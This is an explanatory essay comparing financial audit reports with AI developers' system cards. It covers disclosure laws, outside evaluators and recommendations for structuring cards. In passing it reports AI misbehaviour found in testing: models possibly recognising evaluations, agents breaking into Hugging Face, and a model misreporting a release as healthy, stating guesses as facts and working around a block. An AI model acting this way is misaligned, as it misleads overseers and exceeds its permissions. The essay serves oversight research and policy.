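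In the headings, Anthropic says it is only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the separate claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Their combined strength depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds that the model is safe, and each argument rests on evidence that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Four independent arguments would raise the odds of safety to 81 to 1, but if all four rested on the same evidence, the odds would be only 3 to 1.

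The real arguments probably fall somewhere in between. Experience with earlier models and tests of current ones could both be misleading if models have been recognising tests all along. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

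This report is much closer to a reasoned judgement than most of what auditors publish. An outsider can see which step in the reasoning looks weakest and say why. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

Splitting the evidence between documents makes it harder for readers to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, justified the release largely by comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall, and Anthropic had found no new alignment problems of concern. This reasoning is sensible and saves many pages. But any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5, and someone who read only the later card could not check for one.

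Comparisons can also hide a gradual change. In the July card, Anthropic described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, while Mowshowitz quotes its November assessment of Mythos 5.2 as "low". The change in wording may reflect a real change of opinion or just how Anthropic framed the question. A reader would have to trace the assessment through several documents to find out which.

System cards also already repeat material from earlier cards. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of the 5.2 card and earlier versions, and covered only what was new. Some of this repetition is harmless, as when an auditor describes the same forestry valuation every year. But Anthropic published cards in June, July, September and November, so its readers have to pick out the new material far more often than shareholders do.

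### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a web page on 3 September, alongside a short safety overview. Many of the overview's numbered conclusions compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer in high-risk scenarios and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

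Such comparisons are easy to follow, but an improvement doesn't show that a model is safe enough. A model that gives dangerous help in 2 per cent of cases is better than one that does so in 4 per cent, but it may still be too dangerous to release if more people use it or if it can do more harm each time. Readers need to know the final level of risk and why the developer accepted it.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because a developer may, even unintentionally, train a model to do well on tests that already exist. OpenAI also clarified how a "honeypot" test, which gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to the model's training and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

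The revised card also stated more fully what the tests could not prove. OpenAI wrote that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the result together with the remaining failures, signs of evaluation awareness and limits on monitoring. Anyone who read the card on the day of release, when most journalists and customers were paying attention, saw a less complete version of these important caveats.

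Anthropic also corrects its cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, it added a list of changes. Most were small, such as replacing "Mythos" with "Fable" in some charts, but one credited the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an outside organisation, for contributing to a biology test. The original card had left unclear who helped with that test.

Both companies listed and dated their changes, which is good practice because readers who return to the card can quickly see what is different. But a dated list doesn't prompt customers who have already made a decision to look again.

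### Google's cards

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, summarises its safety results in a model card and puts the full results in a separate safety report. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), which predates the current Gemini 4, describes its purpose as giving "essential information", including known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. Google says it may update its cards from time to time.

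Google DeepMind bases its reasons for a release on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which corresponds to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google first identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. It then tests whether a model has reached them, and plans safeguards in advance. As with Anthropic, readers most need to know how Google decided whether the model had reached one of these levels.

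In the safety report for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described how it decided which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios deserved attention. It estimated how much harm each might cause, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It called these estimates "highly uncertain" because there was so little historical data. They were still useful for setting priorities, since a company can be fairly sure that one danger is worse than another without knowing how bad either would be.

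This caveat is in the full report. People are more likely to read a short card, and the audit research gives some reason to prefer short documents, but a summary that leaves out the main uncertainty may give readers too much confidence. Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", so readers have to check each report to learn whether anyone outside the company tested that model.

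### Studies of how good the cards are

Not long ago, the main complaint was that developers might not publish a system card at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without one, although it had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before to report its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. When Fortune (2025) asked about it, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a card.

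By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had compared what seven developers published about dangerous capabilities. The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the level of detail on biological and chemical risks as high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus card, which covers more than ten tests in 16 pages, and as moderate for Google. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published nothing on these risks for its R1 model.

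These grades are out of date, because all three developers have since released several newer models. The grades also measured how much a developer disclosed, not how good its tests were, so a company could get a high grade for a detailed account of a badly designed experiment.

Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a more exact standard, STREAM, in August 2025 for how developers should report tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies. An assessor checks a report against a list of items and grades each item as fully met, partly met or not met.

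The items follow the order of an experiment. A developer should explain what danger the test relates to, how it built and graded the questions, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. It should also give a human comparison, because a model's score of 60 per cent on virology questions could be alarming if specialists would get 40 per cent, or trivial if they would get 95. Finally, the developer should explain how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have led to a different one. Meeting this last item would answer Mowshowitz's question about the biology threshold.

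As with any checklist, developers might learn to satisfy STREAM by writing a sentence for every item without making their tests more convincing, just as some auditors followed the rules on key audit matters with standard paragraphs. Developers also can't easily publish full details of how they test a model for biological weapons risks without helping someone build a weapon. So a developer may have a good reason for a partial grade, but readers can't always tell that reason from an excuse.

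Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined whether the cards were transparent and verifiable, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the headline results.

A result that nobody else can reproduce may still be correct. Anthropic may have used private test questions so that a model could not have learned the answers from the internet, or examined the internals of a model that outsiders cannot download. But readers then have to trust both the company's description of the test and its interpretation of the result. Giving an outside tester access to the questions or the model might solve this problem, while a longer system card would not.

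The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by academics led by a group at Stanford University, covers a much wider range of subjects, including the data and computing power used in training. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the index added new questions and companies. Scores can also fall even as the safety sections of cards get longer, because a developer can describe a model's dangers in detail while keeping its training data secret.

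### What the law requires

Several of these disclosures are no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one.

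The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer can put all this in a system card instead of a separate document.

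A few paragraphs could satisfy the law's requirement to "summarise" as well as 300 pages could, and the law does not require developers to explain which result would have stopped the release. Developers may also remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

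SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly but wrongly considered a risk low would therefore usually avoid a penalty, but one that left out a contradictory test result might not. The attorney general has some power over what a card contains, but can use it only after publication and only if someone notices the problem.

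New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law after amendments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

In the European Union, by contrast, the fullest document goes to the regulator. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a developer sends the European AI Office a model report around the time of release. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August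 2026.

The model report must contain much of what readers of system cards would like to see. The developer must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins it allowed, and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include any available reports by independent evaluators. The public may see little of this, because signatories agree to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

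| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public, through a transparency report or system card |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The public, with incident reports to the state |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | In use, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

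None of the three requires an auditor to give a public opinion on a system card. The EU code comes closest to requiring outside work, because signatories must normally use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluators can be found. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but California's legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

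### Invited evaluators

Outsiders mostly contribute to system cards by invitation. Anthropic's 5.2 card includes METR's report on capabilities and testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. For the Claude 4 Opus card in 2025, experts from the accounting firm Deloitte tried to get dangerous biological knowledge out of the model.

Outside evaluators bring skills and methods that a developer may lack, and they have less reason to want a model released. For example, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That speedup affected a release decision, and METR published its estimate under its own name, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

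But a test of one capability is much narrower than an audit. An evaluator who finds that a model cannot carry out a long hacking operation on its own has not checked the biology results, the description of the safeguards or the company's conclusion about overall risk. Readers who see a respected evaluator named in a card may assume that the evaluator vouches for more of the document than it does. The developer also usually decides which outsiders to invite, which version of the model they receive and how long they have. Unless the card gives those details, readers will find it hard to judge how much weight to give a favorable result.

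People with no special access do much of the remaining checking. Mowshowitz, cheema and Simula's researchers worked from the published cards. They can find a missing explanation or an inconsistency between two figures, but not a failed test the developer never mentioned.

### The auditors six companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page accord.

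A company first sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them separately. An independent board committee receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed.

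| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls, which is slightly odd because an auditor needs a standard to compare a company's practice with. For example, if the standard requires a company to monitor its agents' access to outside systems, the auditor can check whether it does. An auditor who arrives while the company is still writing the standard may be able to help improve it, but could then end up judging their own advice.

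The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges are voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

It is also unclear how much the auditors will examine. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites a Reuters report quoting the White House statement, which describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". The accord asks for a narrower assessment of whether the controls are working. An auditor might confirm that a company's software checks every action its agents take without assessing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Neither description mentions checking the system card.

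Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still good, since financial auditors have sometimes failed even under detailed rules on these points.

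Desai wants the auditors' reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly, so that boards, regulators and customers know how much confidence to place in them. But under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the reports go to the board committee, and the deadlines do not require anyone to publish them. AI auditors would not have to give the public even the standard opinion that shareholders received before the audit reforms.

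A company could still choose to publish its auditor's findings or summarise them in its next system card. In California, a large developer whose auditor helped assess catastrophic risks would have to disclose the extent of that involvement, but would not have to publish the auditor's report.

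## How far does the comparison between audit reports and system cards hold?

Audit research is a good guide to how people write about difficult judgements, but a poor guide to how much system cards benefit the public. Applying it to system cards also requires care, because developers write their own cards, whereas auditors report on other companies.

### Who writes the document

A system card is closer to a company's accounts than to an auditor's report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats system cards as the equivalent of financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures as the equivalent of internal controls. When Anthropic explains in a card why a model has not crossed a biology threshold, it is like Carillion's managers explaining their contract revenue. The closest equivalent to a key audit matter (KAM) would be a statement by someone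 outside Anthropic who had examined that explanation.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

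Few auditors have written anything so frank, and their rules discourage them from suggesting that a matter remains unresolved. METR does not always find fault. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But an auditor examines all the accounts before choosing the hardest matters, whereas METR's May review covered one section of one report, so readers cannot infer that the other sections were less troublesome.

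Because of this difference in authorship, studies of how auditors word their entries are most relevant to external reviewers, while studies of how companies rewrote their notes are more relevant to developers. METR's review offers a parallel to those rewrites. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, so METR also reviewed the expected changes, but it advised readers to start with its original review, which showed what it had first objected to. Investors usually can't see an auditor's first objections, because companies revise their notes before the auditor's report comes out.

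A listed company must have an audit, but an AI developer can often decide whether to invite a reviewer. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a trust with the power to request an external review of the August report had not done so. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes money. Auditors also depend on their clients, so the evidence that they avoid friction with clients applies at least as strongly to AI reviewers. Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the US government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

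### What readers already know

The best explanation for why share prices did not react to audit reports is that British investors had already heard about most of the risks that auditors named. This explanation does not apply to a newly discovered ability of an AI model. A new model has no past annual reports or calls with analysts, so its card may be the first public account of what it can do. Mistakes in a first account are also more harmful, because readers have little to compare it with.

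However, much of a system card is familiar from earlier ones. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* skipped parts of that card because earlier models had come with "very similar documents". The audit finding still holds for repeated descriptions of training or safeguards.

### No settled standards and no overall opinion

Financial auditors follow detailed standards that inspectors enforce, while AI developers largely choose their own. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and as the company's own view of what best practice should be. External reviewers of AI systems have little more guidance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role and that more than 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or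 proposals.

American auditors changed few procedures when they had to disclose critical audit matters (CAMs), perhaps partly because detailed standards already governed much of their work. An AI developer has more freedom, so knowing that its results will be published could affect its testing more. It might add a test that outsiders would expect, or avoid one that could produce an awkward result.

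An auditor's report also includes an overall opinion. If that opinion is clean, investors who read about a new risk can assume that the auditor was satisfied, which may be why even previously unknown risks did not move share prices. A model's release shows only that its developer, who wants to sell it, was satisfied. Bad news in a system card should therefore worry readers more than similar news in a key audit matter (KAM).

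### A few developers and many cards

Researchers could study audit reports statistically because there were so many. The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* (2016) covered 278 from the second year alone. By contrast, four developers took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The smallest effect a study can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If a study of 500 audit reports can detect a price change of 0.2 per cent, a similar study of 20 system cards could detect only a change of about 1 per cent or more. Those 20 cards might also come from only five companies, so one company's habits could easily distort the result. Researchers studying system cards will therefore have to rely more on close reading and experiments.

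System cards appear more often than annual audit reports, so their wording could become standard sooner. The FRC found that audit firms innovated significantly in the first year of expanded reports and more slowly in the second. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 45 days after its card for Fable 5, so a developer could reach its second or third card within months. But models change faster than most companies' accounts, which gives card writers more new information to report.

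Frequent releases also make it harder for reviewers to keep up. An auditor's report accompanies the accounts, but METR's review of the February Risk Report came out in May. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Several audiences and some dangerous details

Auditors write mainly for shareholders, but Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to check AI developers' claims. A hospital may want to know how often a model gives wrong medical advice, while a government official may care more about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Surveys of which key audit matters (KAMs) investors found useful are therefore weak evidence of what either would want from a system card.

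Auditors and developers also leave things out for different reasons. Auditors avoid publishing original information about a company because its managers are supposed to disclose it. The *Brydon Review Final Report* (2019), an independent British review of auditing, complained that many auditors were "hiding behind the need only to confirm and verify". It recommended that they sometimes publish information the company had not. A developer may have a better reason to withhold details of a biology test, since they could help someone build a weapon.

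METR's pilot study partly solved this problem. Each company decided which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but METR reports that the companies had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not made it withhold anything important to its conclusions. A KAM includes no such statement about what the auditor left out. The audit evidence shows that limits on disclosing new facts produce vague entries. AI reviewers face the same risk, but METR's example suggests they may be able to avoid it.

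### Why audit reports are a useful guide

Despite these differences, auditors and developers have similar reasons to write cautiously. *The art of conversation* calls an audit a credence good, a service whose quality customers struggle to judge even after buying it. The quality of safety testing is also hard to judge, because even an unsafe model may, by luck, cause no disaster. If readers cannot tell careful work from careless work, auditors and developers gain little from candour, and it can bring complaints, lawsuits or unwanted attention.

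As expected, some AI model cards already contain generic safety language. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined cards for models that anyone can download. The amount of safety language depended more on who developed a model than on its popularity or technical features, and cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another. Safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found that the 100 cards it examined often mentioned safety testing but rarely described it in depth.

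The leading developers' cards are far more detailed and contain many findings. But Brundage and colleagues say companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often vague and therefore hard to verify. California's penalties for misleading statements give developers another reason to avoid precise claims. A long list of tests can also make the testing look more rigorous than it was, as can an auditor's list of procedures. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting tests, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of good testing.

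### Why it could mislead

Much of the audit research measures whether a disclosure is valuable to investors, which can differ greatly from its value to public safety. Suppose a card reveals a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will cause £5 trillion of damage and bankrupt a developer worth £500 billion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is £50 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value. The study by Lennox and colleagues could not have detected so small a price change. Yet the expected damage is £500 million, and the card might be the only warning the public gets.

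The share price could even rise. A card showing that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws would alarm some security officials, but it might also attract customers. A price reaction would then show that the card contained news, but not that it made anyone safer.

Aviation may be a better guide to whether developers can judge their own products. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX, under authority delegated by the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. After the crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft, which an auditor cannot do by issuing a report.

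Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes a related objection to California's law, which it says requires developers to describe their safety work but not to prove that it works. It argues that disclosure changes behaviour only when regulators also set and enforce standards, and points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. Disclosure could have been useful without being enough to prevent the crash, but the objection is a good reason not to expect better system cards to replace regulation.

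### Which findings carry over

Findings about audit reports apply best to system cards when they depend on ordinary habits of writing and reading, and least when they depend on share prices or accounting figures.

| Audit finding | Carries over | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writers reuse old text and stay close to their peers' | Well | It saves effort and avoids attention in both fields |
| Naming a difficult subject does not tell readers how serious the problem is | Well | Readers of a card also need to know what the tests found |
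| Companies revise their own disclosures when an outsider will comment on them | Well, if there is an external reviewer | METR expected Anthropic to revise its report |
| Highlighting some matters draws attention away from others | With caution | The experiments used investors and short accounts |
| Disclosure changed little of the underlying work | With caution | Developers have more freedom over what they test |
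| Auditors may become more lenient about a figure once they plan to disclose it | With caution | The experiments conflict, and auditors were judging someone else's figures |
| Investors already knew most of the risks | Hardly at all, except for repeated material | A card may be the first public account of a model |
| Share prices did not react | Hardly at all | Prices leave out most of the harm to the public |
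| Accruals and audit fees changed little | Hardly at all | Neither measures the quality of safety testing |

The finding about leniency applies more directly to external reviewers than to developers. Like an auditor, a reviewer decides whether to press someone else for a correction, and may press less hard after planning a public warning. A developer that warns the public about its own model might instead feel freer to release it, but the experiments with auditors did not test this.

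## What should a system card say, and how should it be arranged?

A system card should open with a few key judgements, each with a conclusion, the evidence for and against it, and the results that would overturn it. Detailed results should come next, in tables with the same layout on every card. A linked document should hold the descriptions of methods that rarely change. The audit research supports some of these recommendations much better than others, and each has a drawback.

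### Choose the judgements by a stated rule

A system card's opening section should include any conclusion that the release depended on and that was either hard to reach or disputed. This rule resembles the American definition of a critical audit matter (CAM), which must relate to material accounts and involve especially difficult judgement, but the rule also covers disputed conclusions. A developer therefore could not leave out a conclusion by calling it easy if an external reviewer or its own safety staff had rejected the reasoning.

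Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains about five conclusions that meet this test. Anthropic used each one to help decide which safeguards the model needed or whether its risk was acceptable.

| Conclusion in the card | Why it was hard to reach |
|---|---|
| The model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" |
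| The risk from automated AI research is low | The most concrete tests had become too easy, and there were early signs of acceleration |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Anthropic had recently raised it from "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| The model cannot yet carry out complete, novel cyberattacks on its own | Anthropic thought it was getting closer to that level |
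| The model has not conclusively reached the higher tier for harmful manipulation | A version without safeguards scored in that tier's range, but only against simulated people |

The finding that the model rarely refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects would stay in the body of the card. Customers may care about it, but the decision to release the model probably did not depend on it.

The eye-tracking experiment by Sirois and colleagues gives moderate support for a short list, because readers reached the relevant notes sooner when the audit report pointed to them. It also provides the best objection to one, because readers gave less attention to everything else when the report had several entries. A school choosing a chatbot should read the tests on self-harm, but five entries about catastrophes may draw its attention away from them. A short guide after the key judgements could direct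 schools, hospitals and software companies to the sections they need.

System cards should have no minimum number of entries. In interviews, American auditors described writing needless critical audit matters (CAMs) because their firms did not want to report none, and then struggling to drop them. This is fairly strong evidence that even an informal minimum produces padding, although the interviews covered only the first year of CAMs.

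A developer could still report no key judgements. To discourage this, the card should give a one-line reason for each conclusion the developer considered but left out. American auditors already write such explanations but keep them in their files. An empty section might be right for a small model that is weaker than its predecessors, but it would be hard to defend for a developer's most capable model.

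### Report the findings on both sides

KPMG's entry on Carillion identified the right subject and listed the audit procedures, but did not tell readers whether the company's estimates were optimistic. KPMG's earlier report on Rolls-Royce did tell readers this about that company's estimates. For each key judgement, a system card should therefore report what the tests found as well as what the testers did.

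AI developers already publish more findings than most auditors, but evidence against a card's conclusion can be hard to find. In its summary of the September card, Anthropic wrote that outside testing by METR was consistent with its own assessment of automated research. METR thought the model probably could not automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it also thought one result was consistent with an above-trend increase in some relevant capabilities. Anthropic did not hide this evidence, since it printed METR's full statement about 40 pages into the card, but anyone who read only the summary would have missed it.

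The audit evidence shows that keen investors want findings, but not that they make better decisions with them, and Britain's new requirement for more findings has yet to take effect. Readers can also misunderstand a frank warning. Köhler and colleagues found in an experiment that a warning about a fragile valuation improved professionals' opinion of the company. An entry should therefore explain how unfavourable evidence affected the conclusion, for example that it lowered the developer's confidence but was too narrow to change the result.

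### Say what would change the conclusion

Readers who know what would reverse a conclusion can judge how close the developer came to a different one. The evidence from auditing is weakest on this point, because auditors seldom explain what would have changed their conclusions. The nearest equivalent is the materiality threshold in British reports, which shows how large an error would have to be to matter.

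*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on tests of advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025. None explicitly stated when its findings would become obsolete, for example after substantial further training or a change in how people used the model. The STREAM checklist also includes a request for developers to state which results would have led to a different conclusion. An entry should provide both pieces of information, because a model might stay far below a dangerous score on a test that has become irrelevant, for instance because a new tool lets the model control laboratory equipment.

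Developers can reasonably object that experts weigh many imperfect tests together, so no single score should be decisive. A published limit also gives a developer a reason to train a model to score just below it, or to change the limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between risk reports. The threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thought that its models might significantly help such people but that they did not meet the new threshold.

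If a developer has changed a threshold since its last system card, it should print the old wording beside the new. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the model might not have been below the threshold under the old wording, and a reader who sees only the current result cannot know this. The developer should also name results that would make it reconsider its conclusion, without promising that any one of them would settle the question.

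### Mark what has changed

Auditors' key audit matters (KAMs) repeat much of the previous year's text and topics, which is strong evidence that readers need help finding what is new. There is much less evidence that marking the changes would help. In its entry on Carillion's contracts, KPMG marked the risk as lower than the year before, only months before the company's huge write-off. A system card that uses a label such as "lower risk" should also give the reason, because the label is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

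Small changes of wording can be hard to interpret. In its June card's conclusion on automated research, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to being able "to substitute" for its researchers. In the corresponding sentence in September, it wrote "to fully substitute". Anthropic may have added "fully" to concede that the model could now do much of a researcher's job, or to match the policy, which already referred to full substitution. Readers would know which if Anthropic had marked the change and briefly explained it.

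The published evidence changed more than the conclusion between Anthropic's June and September system cards. In the June card, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model by its staff and described five failures in detail. In one, the model reported that a new software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. In 41 of the 886 uses, it stated unverified guesses as facts, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In the September card, Anthropic described similar weaknesses in general terms, without examples or counts. It wrote that they were more modest than in some earlier models, but readers could not check this by comparing the two cards.

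### Name what is missing and why

The American auditors whom Griffith and colleagues interviewed mostly kept unpublished information about their clients out of their critical audit matters (CAMs), sometimes by being vague. This is good evidence, though from interviews, that a norm against revealing anything new makes disclosures less useful. An AI developer should not leave a fact out of a system card merely because the public doesn't know it yet.

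Some facts should still stay private, such as test details that could help someone build a weapon or research methods that could help a developer's competitors. In its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic named two categories of text it had removed. These were text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse and commercially sensitive text that Anthropic thought lacked enough public benefit to justify publishing. It also asked internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

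System cards could use the same method, but a category such as "commercially sensitive" can cover almost anything. The developer should therefore put the label beside the conclusion that depends on the missing evidence and give as much information as it safely can. For example, a developer that won't publish its exact rate of progress might still say whether it is closer to 1.2 or 1.9 times the old rate.

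An external reviewer can help by describing the kind of evidence it saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material behind METR's opinion of Anthropic's February Risk Report. That material included an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions from a staff survey. Readers cannot check it, but they know METR's opinion rests on more than the public report.

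### Use layers instead of cutting detail

A short card would be easier to read, and even experts skip parts of a long one, as the reviewer did in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But specialists use the detail. The cards contained enough information for Simula's researchers and the critics of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness to find gaps in the evidence.

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI testing and heard that evaluators used test reports more than policymakers did. Evaluators needed them to reproduce results and get the best performance from models, while policymakers had little time and read them at a high level. Ten people are too few to show how most readers behave, but plausibly no single length suits both groups.

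The solution is to arrange the material in layers:

- The key judgements come first, at about a page each.
- The results and the developer's interpretation of them follow, in as much detail as specialists need.
- A linked document holds the method descriptions and company policies that stay the same from one model to the next.

Anthropic's passages on its web crawler and its treatment of contract workers, for example, are almost the same in June and September. Anthropic could move them to the linked document without loss.

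Auditing offers only modest evidence for this arrangement. The FRC is moving standard text from British auditors' reports to its website, but nobody has measured the effect. Shortening a report does not by itself make it more specific. Among the British reports from 2021, the shorter ones contained a larger share of stock phrases.

The best objection to layers is that they make evidence harder to trace, as Anthropic's separate cards and Risk Reports already do. A developer may also rewrite a page after a card links to it. Each card should therefore link to a dated, permanent copy, and each key judgement should link to the exact results that support it.

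Layers can also contradict each other. In its June card, Anthropic described alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication. A developer can avoid this by writing each conclusion once and reusing the same words wherever it appears.

### Put results in tables that readers can compare

Standard tables can make numbers easier to compare, although standard wording makes KAMs less informative. Digital tags let researchers compare Japanese KAMs on a large scale. This is good evidence that a common structure helps researchers, but weaker evidence that it helps ordinary readers.

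AI results need more of this structure. *Evaluation Cards* collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent limit about half the time.

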